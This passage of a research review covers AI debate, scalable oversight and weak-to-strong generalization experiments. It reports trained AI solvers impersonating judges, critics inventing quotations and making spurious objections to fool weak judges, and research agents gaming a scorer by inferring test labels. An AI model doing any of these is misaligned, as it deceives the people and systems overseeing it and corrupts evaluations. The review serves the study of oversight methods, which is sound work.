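| Majority vote of a small group after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
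| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first row and the last two rows were statistically significant. An earlier study with a similar design, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used COVID-19 claims and people with opposing beliefs about them. Carro and colleagues report larger gains, though their participants started from a lower level.

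The experiment gives stronger evidence that people improved after a debate than that debate works better than consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below chance, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. At those sizes, the 9-point gap between their final scores has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

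Voting helped about as much as Condorcet's calculation would suggest. Of the participants who read a debate, 61.3% answered its question correctly. If three participants with that accuracy made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 67% of the time. The actual votes came close, at 62.5% and 65.3%, so the participants' remaining errors may have been fairly independent. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

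People also had some sense of when they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74% had the right answer. Someone collecting training data could keep only the confident verdicts, though this would discard most of the verdicts collected.

These were short factual debates, many of which a person could settle with a few minutes' reading. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. They acknowledge that the questions were difficult because they were unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't test the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

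### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily a debater can sway a judge without better evidence. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, two AIs accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty, and both could use only facts from the story. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

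The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias. Some versions were needlessly long, some used technical jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some tried to fix the judge's attention on an early piece of information. The side with the rewritten speeches sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

On average, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each trick to establish its effect separately.

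Recognising a trick seemed to weaken it. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. But only 30% of participants identified the side, and only 11% identified the kind of trick. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. Looking at physical evidence may have helped them, or they may have been better judges to begin with.

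Two features of the design probably made the tricks look more effective than they would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent rebutted the original argument and couldn't point out a fallacy the researchers had added later, which is the kind of reply debate relies on. The study also had no consultancy group, so it doesn't show whether a lone adviser could have used the same tricks more successfully.

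Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, and there were only four stories, so the gap may reflect two of them being easier to solve.

### How both results can be true

People can learn from a debate and still be open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the truth when two copies of the same AI argued under the same instructions, while Liu and colleagues measured how far verdicts moved when only one side had an advantage.

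If the two results applied to the same debates, judges would be right 57.6% of the time when neither side used tricks, about 49% when only the dishonest side did, and about 66% when only the honest side did. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment beat chance by 7.6 points, so a trick that lowered accuracy by 8.6 points would eliminate that advantage.

Training would give both debaters a reason to use whatever persuades the judge. If a trick helped true and false cases equally, its effects might cancel out and leave the truth with its original advantage. A trick that helped false cases more would do more damage. For instance, a long, technical speech might give a liar more places to hide an error. Liu and colleagues' main estimate combines true and false cases, so it can't be used to distinguish between these two possibilities.

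### AI judges and the critic's advantage

Training an AI with debate takes far more verdicts than people could give, so the judge will often be another AI. Carro and colleagues also ran their debates with AI judges and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

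These AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debate. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general belief, it chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. This result may reflect how AIs follow instructions as much as how they respond to arguments.

Discussion among AI judges improved their accuracy only when the panel included different models. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after discussing a debate, while seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64%. In three-judge panels of copies, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. Forcing the copies to reach a consensus made them less accurate.

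Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when an AI judge benefits from debate. In their experiments, one AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. Nothing was hidden from the judge. In the consultancy version, the first AI defended its own solution without a critic, so no AI had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

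Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The study also measured how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem itself.

| AI that solves and criticises | Judge | Change in judge's score from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts in debate where the judge checked for itself |
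|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 53% |

The gains came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the first row, a simpler prompt halved the gain to 7.3 points, because the judge then did better in consultancy.

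Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less when a critic was present. In consultancy, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts, but in debate it mostly summarised what each side said.

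In all five pairings, the stronger AI was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate worked in only three, so this advantage was not enough. The critic also had to know something the judge didn't, and the judge had to be able to use it. In those three pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, which suggests that it mostly adopted the critic's better judgement.

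Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in the three successes and failed in the two others, so the experiments can't show which one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate about logic puzzles even though it could solve only 12.5% of them alone, so this minimum can't simply be the ability to solve the problems.

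Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. The theory of debate relies on many rounds to narrow a dispute to one small point, and these experiments give little evidence about whether that narrowing works.

### Training with debate

A judge who does well with untrained debaters may still fail once the debaters learn which arguments win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which attacked it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the answer was right, without seeing the correct answer.

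The judge considered each debate eight times. If it sided with the solver six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution with no criticism. Another version used a verifiable reward, with a program checking the answer.

The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the verifiable reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two.

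Two points is a small gain, and the comparison rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the verifiable reward. The results after the peak matter more. In the baseline, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues could see where the peak was because they knew the correct answers, but someone training an AI on questions without known answers couldn't tell when to stop.

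Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline solver's solutions contained comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic was there to attack the solution, the solver didn't learn such crude tricks, though it still skipped steps.

The critic also learned tricks. In a preliminary version with no length limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that accuracy collapsed during training without a limit. The researchers then penalised criticisms over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge reject the solution. A limit may also stop the critic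 from explaining a subtle error properly.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One version of its instructions was to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly accept this. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer and point out that users would see only the solver's answer after training.

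The strength of the judge affected how many rounds were useful. With the ordinary judge, letting the solver reply to the critic added nothing. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the ordinary judge.

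Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to make the judge's task easier. In one, the judge compared two solutions, and in the other, the solver wrote short numbered steps. Both did worse than the baseline, and in these experiments neither protected an AI judge from a solver that was learning to exploit it. People may still find it easier to compare solutions than to score them, and easier to check small steps than whole arguments.

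Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) that gave less encouraging results. It used a similar set-up, in which a solver, a critic and a weaker AI judge worked on mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems Wells and colleagues used, most of which the model could solve before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by restricting its reasoning. But Kenton and colleagues needed word limits in their own study, which suggests, as they acknowledge, that the critic will normally learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it.

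Liu and colleagues wrote rhetorical tricks into their debates, while the critics in these two studies learned such tricks just from being rewarded for winning.

### Asking the AIs to settle it themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the judge less to do. Two AIs that disagree look for the point their disagreement depends on, examine the evidence about it, and may change their minds. The judge then reads the discussion and gives an answer. In the debates used for comparison, each AI had to keep defending its first answer.

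The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that two AIs had answered differently, with one of them correct. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. On their own, they were right 19.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two AIs, and 62.1% after a collaborative discussion.

The judge contributed very little to that last figure. The two AIs agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy was therefore almost the same as the share of discussions that ended in the right answer. Accuracy would have been 64.6%, slightly higher than the discussions achieved, if the judge had always trusted the AI in each pair that was more accurate overall, but a judge would need to know which AI that was.

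The method fails when the AIs persuade each other of something false, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A judge who accepts every agreement will not catch these errors. On the hardest set of questions, judges scored about 38% after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had discussed them, compared with 57% after reading the models' separate arguments.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both AIs are honestly looking for the answer. This replaces an assumption about the judge's competence with one about the AIs' motives, which oversight is partly meant to check. They didn't train AIs with this method, so it is unclear what would happen if the AIs were rewarded for agreeing. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration, presumably because those judges could make use of the argument.

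### What the judge has to be able to do

A critic tends to make a judge more suspicious of every solution, including the right ones. Suppose a judge alone accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and that these figures fall to 80% and 30% after the judge hears a critic. If half the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. If 80% of them are right, it falls from 80% to 78%, because out of every 100 solutions the judge rejects 8 more right ones and only 6 more wrong ones.

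In general, if a share *c* of the solutions is right, and criticism lowers acceptance of right solutions by *x* and of wrong ones by *y*, debate makes the judge more accurate when

(1 − *c*)*y* > *cx*.

Training requires less, because a solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. In this example, that difference grows from 30 points to 50 regardless of *c*. Debate strengthens the incentive whenever *y* is larger than *x*. Right solutions may still have earned higher rewards than wrong ones while the critic was fooling the judge, which could explain how Wells and colleagues' solver kept improving.

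Debate helps only if true objections lower the judge's confidence more than false ones do. The judge must check the particular point the critic raises, as the judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings did, but doesn't have to be able to solve the problem or find the flaw. A judge who notices only that someone has objected, or how forcefully, will treat good and bad solutions alike.

Kenton and colleagues found that the judge can be a bottleneck even when the critic can tell whether a solution is right. A critic trained on the correct answers learned to do this reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

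Carro and colleagues' participants moved towards the truth on average, which suggests that people can meet this requirement in short debates about facts. But their debaters weren't trained to persuade those judges, and Liu and colleagues' debaters used tricks chosen by the researchers. Neither experiment shows how well people would judge debates by an AI trained on thousands of their verdicts.

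## How can a strong model become more accurate than the teacher that labels its data?

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the verdicts that an AI learns from. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong pretrained model (the student) instead learns only from a weaker teacher's uncorrected labels, many of which are wrong. To be more accurate than the teacher, the student has to avoid copying some of these mistakes.

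### The first experiments, in 2023

Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model would already have the knowledge a task requires. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, at least roughly, whether the code does what the user asked, so a teacher wouldn't need to explain that. The labels would only have to show the model which part of its knowledge to use.

They used versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. A small model learned a task from correct labels, then labelled new examples for a larger one. The results varied widely between tasks:

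- On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, covering subjects such as science, ethics and the mood of tweets, the PGR (the share of the gap between teacher and correctly trained student that the student closes) was over 0.2 even with very weak teachers. It was often over 0.5 for the largest students.
- On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers, but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size.
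- On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, which is a reward model's job in RLHF, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never over 0.2.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but that doesn't mean the labels helped them. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, because PGR compares it with its teacher and not with the model that had no puzzle training.

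On chess puzzles, the largest student learned more from a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one, than it did directly from the smallest teacher. The same approach brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on human preferences.

These figures show that the effect exists, but the strongest student was GPT-4, so they don't show how large the effect would be with current models.

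### Letting the student trust its own answers

On the language tasks, the most effective remedy was an added confidence loss. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy (CE) between the student's answers and the teacher's labels, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to what the label says. Burns and colleagues added a second term, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

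loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to yes or no).

This is equivalent to training the student towards a blend of the two:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability of yes + α × student's rounded answer.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. If the student's answer is instead rounded to 1 and given a weight of α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, so the student keeps answering "yes".

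The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns the task from the teacher first and later relies more on its own predictions. The cut-off for rounding moves so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes". This uses prior knowledge of the datasets, which the researchers had balanced so that about half the correct answers were "yes".

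With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. The loss reinforces the student's confident predictions, including wrong ones, so it should help only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the teacher.

### Mistakes that are hard to copy

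Even without the confidence loss, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to memorise those mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation based on which examples the student treats as similar.

The teacher was a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counted words could copy this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word, but it would then repeat all the rule's mistakes and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

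The student in the experiment instead used a pretrained language model's representation of each review, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. A review might praise an actor for playing a horrible villain. The rule labels it negative, but it labels many similar reviews positive because they call the acting incredible. A student that treats similar reviews alike can't learn the wrong label without also mislabeling many of the others.

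The theorem makes this precise for one class of examples at a time, such as all the positive reviews. Let α now be the share of them that the teacher gets wrong, and *d* the share on which student and teacher disagree. A number *c* measures how well the mislabelled examples connect to the correctly labelled ones. If a large enough group contains a share *s* of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than *cs* of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbouring examples the same answer, and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often,

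student's error ≤ *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*).

If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time and *c* is 0.9, the student's error is at most *d* − 7%. It is also at least 20% − *d*, because the student repeats every mistake on which it agrees with the teacher. Both bounds can hold only if *d* is at least 13.5%, so this student can't copy its teacher exactly, even if it is trained to. If it disagreed with the teacher as little as the theorem allows, it would be wrong on 6.5% of the examples.

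In the experiment, the student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones:

| Reviews that the rule labelled | Estimated *c* | Teacher wrong | Student wrong (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student could also classify reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. The difference between the two classes fits the theory, but it comes from a single dataset, and the researchers estimated *c* only roughly, using AI-written paraphrases.

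The rule's mistakes are systematic, since it would give the same review the same wrong label every time. The student could correct some of them because they were scattered among correctly labelled reviews with similar meanings. If the rule had mislabelled every review that praised a villain, those similar reviews would have had wrong labels too.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. The result covers tasks where the answer is a number and error is measured as the average squared difference from the correct answer.

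Suppose a courier charges £10 per kilogram, and the teacher guesses £13 for a 1 kg parcel and £16 for a 2 kg parcel. The student model correctly treats price as proportional to weight but has to estimate the rate from the teacher's guesses. The best fit is £9 per kilogram, so the student predicts £9 and £18.

- The teacher's error is (3² + 4²)/2 = 12.5.
- The disagreement between student and teacher is (4² + 2²)/2 = 10.
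- The student's error is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5.

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by 10, exactly the amount of their disagreement.

A drawing explains why. Plot each pair of prices as a point, with the price of the 1 kg parcel on one axis and the price of the 2 kg parcel on the other. All the proportional prices lie on a straight line. The truth, (10, 20), is on the line and the teacher's guess, (13, 16), is off it. The student chooses the nearest point on the line to the teacher's guess, which is where a perpendicular from the guess meets the line, at (9, 18). The three points form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the student, so by Pythagoras

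(teacher to truth)² = (teacher to student)² + (student to truth)².

Dividing each term by two, the number of parcels, gives the three figures above.

The general theorem replaces the line with any convex set of predictors, meaning a set that contains every blend of any two of its members. The truth must be in the set. If the angle at the student were less than 90°, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the set and come closer to the teacher. But the student is already the closest point, so the angle must be at least 90°, and

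student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

The student improves because it can't express part of the teacher's mistake. If the teacher had guessed £12 and £24, a fifth too much for each parcel, the student would have learned a rate of £12 and copied the whole error. The gain also depends on the student being able to express the truth. If the courier really charged £10 plus £3 per kilogram, the teacher's £13 and £16 would be correct. The student would still predict £9 and £18, and the difference between its predictions and the teacher's would measure how much worse it had become. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations when the better model taught the worse one.

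In their other simulations, the student's gain over its teacher almost exactly equaled the disagreement between them. They also tested the idea on real data about molecules, with a 12-layer pretrained network as the student and several 2-layer networks as teachers. For lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, they subtracted each student's disagreement with its teacher from the teacher's error. The student with the lowest result also had the lowest true error. But that error was 1.07, above the theorem's limit of 0.90, so the theorem's assumptions held only approximately.

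*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) later extended the result to classification, where the answer is a category. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a convex set by looking at expected errors. In this analysis, the student is more likely to outperform the teacher if it approximates the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly an average over the teachers that training could have produced. Such an average would cancel mistakes that differ between those teachers, but not ones they all make. The analysis also suggests that more confident predictions can help, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

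Researchers can measure how much a student model disagrees with its teacher without knowing the correct answers. But they can't tell from this whether the student can represent the true function, or whether training has found the closest fit to the teacher. For example, a badly trained student may disagree with its teacher on everything without having learned anything.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its framework, the student's earlier knowledge and the teacher's labels are both biased, and a student trained on those labels still makes errors even with unlimited data. Combining the two sources generally doesn't remove the bias. The student can still become more accurate than its teacher, but it may remain much less accurate than if it had been trained on correct labels.

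### When to stop, and how many labels to use

A student able to copy all of its teacher's mistakes may still become more accurate than the teacher if training stops before it learns them. When Burns and colleagues trained a strong student on labels from a much weaker teacher, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with the end of training, but they needed correct answers to find the peak. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher on held-out examples gave only about a third of that gain.

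Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse why this works in a simplified neural network. The student learns some patterns in the teacher's answers faster than others. After training for a time *t*, it has learned a share

1 − exp(−ψ*t*)

of a pattern whose learning speed is ψ. Suppose the correct part of the teacher's answers has a speed of 1 and the mistakes have a speed of 0.01. At *t* = 5, the student has learned 99% of the correct part and only 5% of the mistakes. At *t* = 500, it has learned at least 99% of both.

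If training stops at a suitable time, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than the square, and that a student trained without stopping ends up with the teacher's error. These results assume an infinitely wide student with unlimited data. If the truth combines simple and complex patterns, the best stopping time for one pattern may be wrong for another, and the improvement can be smaller.

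*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the student as a filter. In the paper's linear model, the student removes noise that the teacher picked up during its own training.

Limiting the number of labels can have a similar effect to stopping training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a student and teacher of the same size and type, both trained to completion. They proved that the student could still outperform the teacher if it received the right number of labels. With too few, it learned too little of the truth, and with too many, it also learned the teacher's noise. When the student had more capacity than the teacher, in one case it still outperformed the teacher only within a certain range of label counts. In the other case, it had to exceed a certain size, and extra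 labels then helped. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which too many teacher-labelled examples also eliminated the student's advantage in real language models.

The labels can even help a student learn something its teacher doesn't know. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) illustrates this with photos of dogs, where a face is an easy clue and a tail is a hard one. A teacher that recognises only faces will correctly label photos that show both. The student can learn what a tail looks like from those photos, then recognise dogs in photos that show only a tail, where the teacher has to guess.

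In a simulation of this, 30% of examples had only the hard clue. The teacher guessed on these and was right 85% of the time overall. A student trained on 75 of the teacher's labels was no more accurate than the teacher, but one trained on 2,000 was. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early in training, then lost accuracy as it began to fit the teacher's wrong labels.

A test with altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar but weaker pattern. The student scored 1.4 percentage points below the teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. The standard deviation across runs was 1 to 4 points, so the larger lead at 1,000 may be partly due to chance.

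### What the teacher has to supply

Weak-to-strong generalization requires less of the teacher than most of the methods in earlier sections. The teacher only has to indicate a concept that the student already has, or, in the words of Burns and colleagues, "elicit what the strong model already knows". The teacher doesn't have to explain the concept or apply it reliably.

Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read the answers to several language tasks from a student model's internal activity. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy. After they trained the student on the weak teacher's labels, a new classifier trained in the same way averaged 78%. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. The flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the student, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.

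The student doesn't need to have seen people use the concept. In another test, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student used representations from a network trained on unlabeled images. The student was right 64.2% of the time after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from correct ones, for a PGR of 0.42.

But the labels have to fit the right concept better than the alternatives. If a teacher usually prefers the longer of two answers, its labels may fit "longer" as well as they fit "better", and a student that knows both concepts could learn to pick the longer answer instead of the better one.

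### Nine AI agents work on the problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least.

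Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They made faster progress when each started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few similar ideas.

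One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, works as follows:

1. Show the student each pair of answers in both orders, and search its internal activity for a signal that favours the same answer whichever comes first. This step uses no labels.
2. The signal could mean either "better" or "worse", so choose the meaning that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
3. Train the student on the teacher's labels, mostly for pairs where the signal and the teacher agree.
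4. Try small random changes to the student, and move towards those that make its choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the answers.
5. Repeat the process 16 times and combine the results.

The second step needs very little from the teacher. Suppose the signal identifies the better answer 90% of the time and the teacher does so 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of pairs. Over 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the teacher's labels will almost certainly agree with the signal on a majority of pairs, which is enough for the student to learn the signal's correct meaning. But if the strongest consistent signal is for length, the student can learn from the teacher's labels only whether to prefer long answers or short ones.

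Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, builds an error model of the teacher. It estimates how often the teacher is right on different kinds of pair, then combines the teacher's label with the student's own opinion using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the chance that A is better is

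(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 95% of the time, the chance falls to 17% and the label stands. The student learns from these corrected probabilities, and the method then uses its new opinions to correct the labels again.

The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on judging mathematics answers and computer code, allowing changes only to the settings. The method that had scored 0.97 worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

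These tests on new tasks are better evidence than the score of 0.97, which is probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They also worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On code, some agents ran the programs, which required neither the teacher nor the student's knowledge.

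Even if the agents had searched honestly, they would have needed correct labels to learn which methods worked, and nobody will have those labels for tasks that people can't judge.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the 0.78 method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers were more helpful. The best result was a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B. They had not yet tried letting it reason first.

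## Are human errors the kind that a stronger student corrects?

Most experiments on weak-to-strong generalization use a small AI model in place of a human teacher. Students often avoid some of the small model's mistakes, but we can't infer from this whether they would avoid a person's.

### How people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences that may make their results too optimistic.

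The first is that future models will probably be very good at imitating people. Language models learn by predicting human text, so they learn what people tend to say about a subject, including their mistakes. Suppose a person labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 800 right. A student that always predicts the correct label will match 800 of the person's labels. A student that also models the person's misconceptions might match all 1,000. Training favours the student that predicts better, so it can push the student to give the person's answer even when that answer is wrong.

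The students in the original experiments had no such practice in predicting small models, which may be why larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. With human teachers, larger students could copy more of the mistakes.

The second difference is that the students had probably seen people use the skills being tested. GPT-4's training text almost certainly included science questions like those in one of the tests, so the weak labels may only have drawn out what the student had already learned. But no human text explains how to judge a program too complicated for any person to understand. A model might learn to judge such programs in some other way, and weak labels might not draw out that ability as easily. The student that learned from AlexNet's labels had never seen labelled images before, which is some evidence that weak labels can draw out abilities not learned from human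 examples, though people find sorting photographs easy, unlike judging such programs.

### Two teachers who are right equally often

Suppose Carla and Dan label emails as fraudulent or genuine, and each is right 80% of the time. Carla is careless and mislabels a random fifth of the emails. Dan is careful but mistakes every fake delivery notice for a real one, and these fakes make up a fifth of the emails.

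A student that can recognise a fake delivery notice will see that Carla calls 80% of them fraudulent. If it gives each kind of email the label she uses most often, it will label every email correctly. The same student will learn from Dan to call delivery notices genuine. It will be right 80% of the time, just as he is, however many emails he labels.

The student's accuracy depends on how often the teacher is wrong about each kind of item that the student can recognise. The teachers in this table all make the same number of mistakes:

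| Where the teacher's mistakes fall | Teacher right | Student right |
|---|---|---|
| On all emails, 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
| On half the emails, 40% of the time | 80% | 100% |
| On a third of the emails, 60% of the time | 80% | 67% |
| On a fifth of the emails, every time | 80% | 80% |

The third student does worse than its teacher, because it always makes a mistake that the teacher makes only 60% of the time.

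A less perceptive student could learn to detect fraud better from Dan's labels. If half the emails are fraudulent, fake delivery notices make up two fifths of the fraud, and Dan labels the other 60% correctly. A student that could spot fraud but not tell one kind from another would therefore learn to label all of it fraudulent, which is correct. A stronger student can tell more kinds of email apart, so it can learn more of its teacher's habits, including his mistakes.

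Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random errors using a medium-sized model's internal representation of science questions. Each teacher used part of the representation and each student used all of it, so a student could reproduce its teacher's answers exactly. The students hardly improved on these teachers. When the researchers instead took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the teachers, the students became much more accurate than the labels. When they randomly flipped some of a teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy, which suggests that it removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

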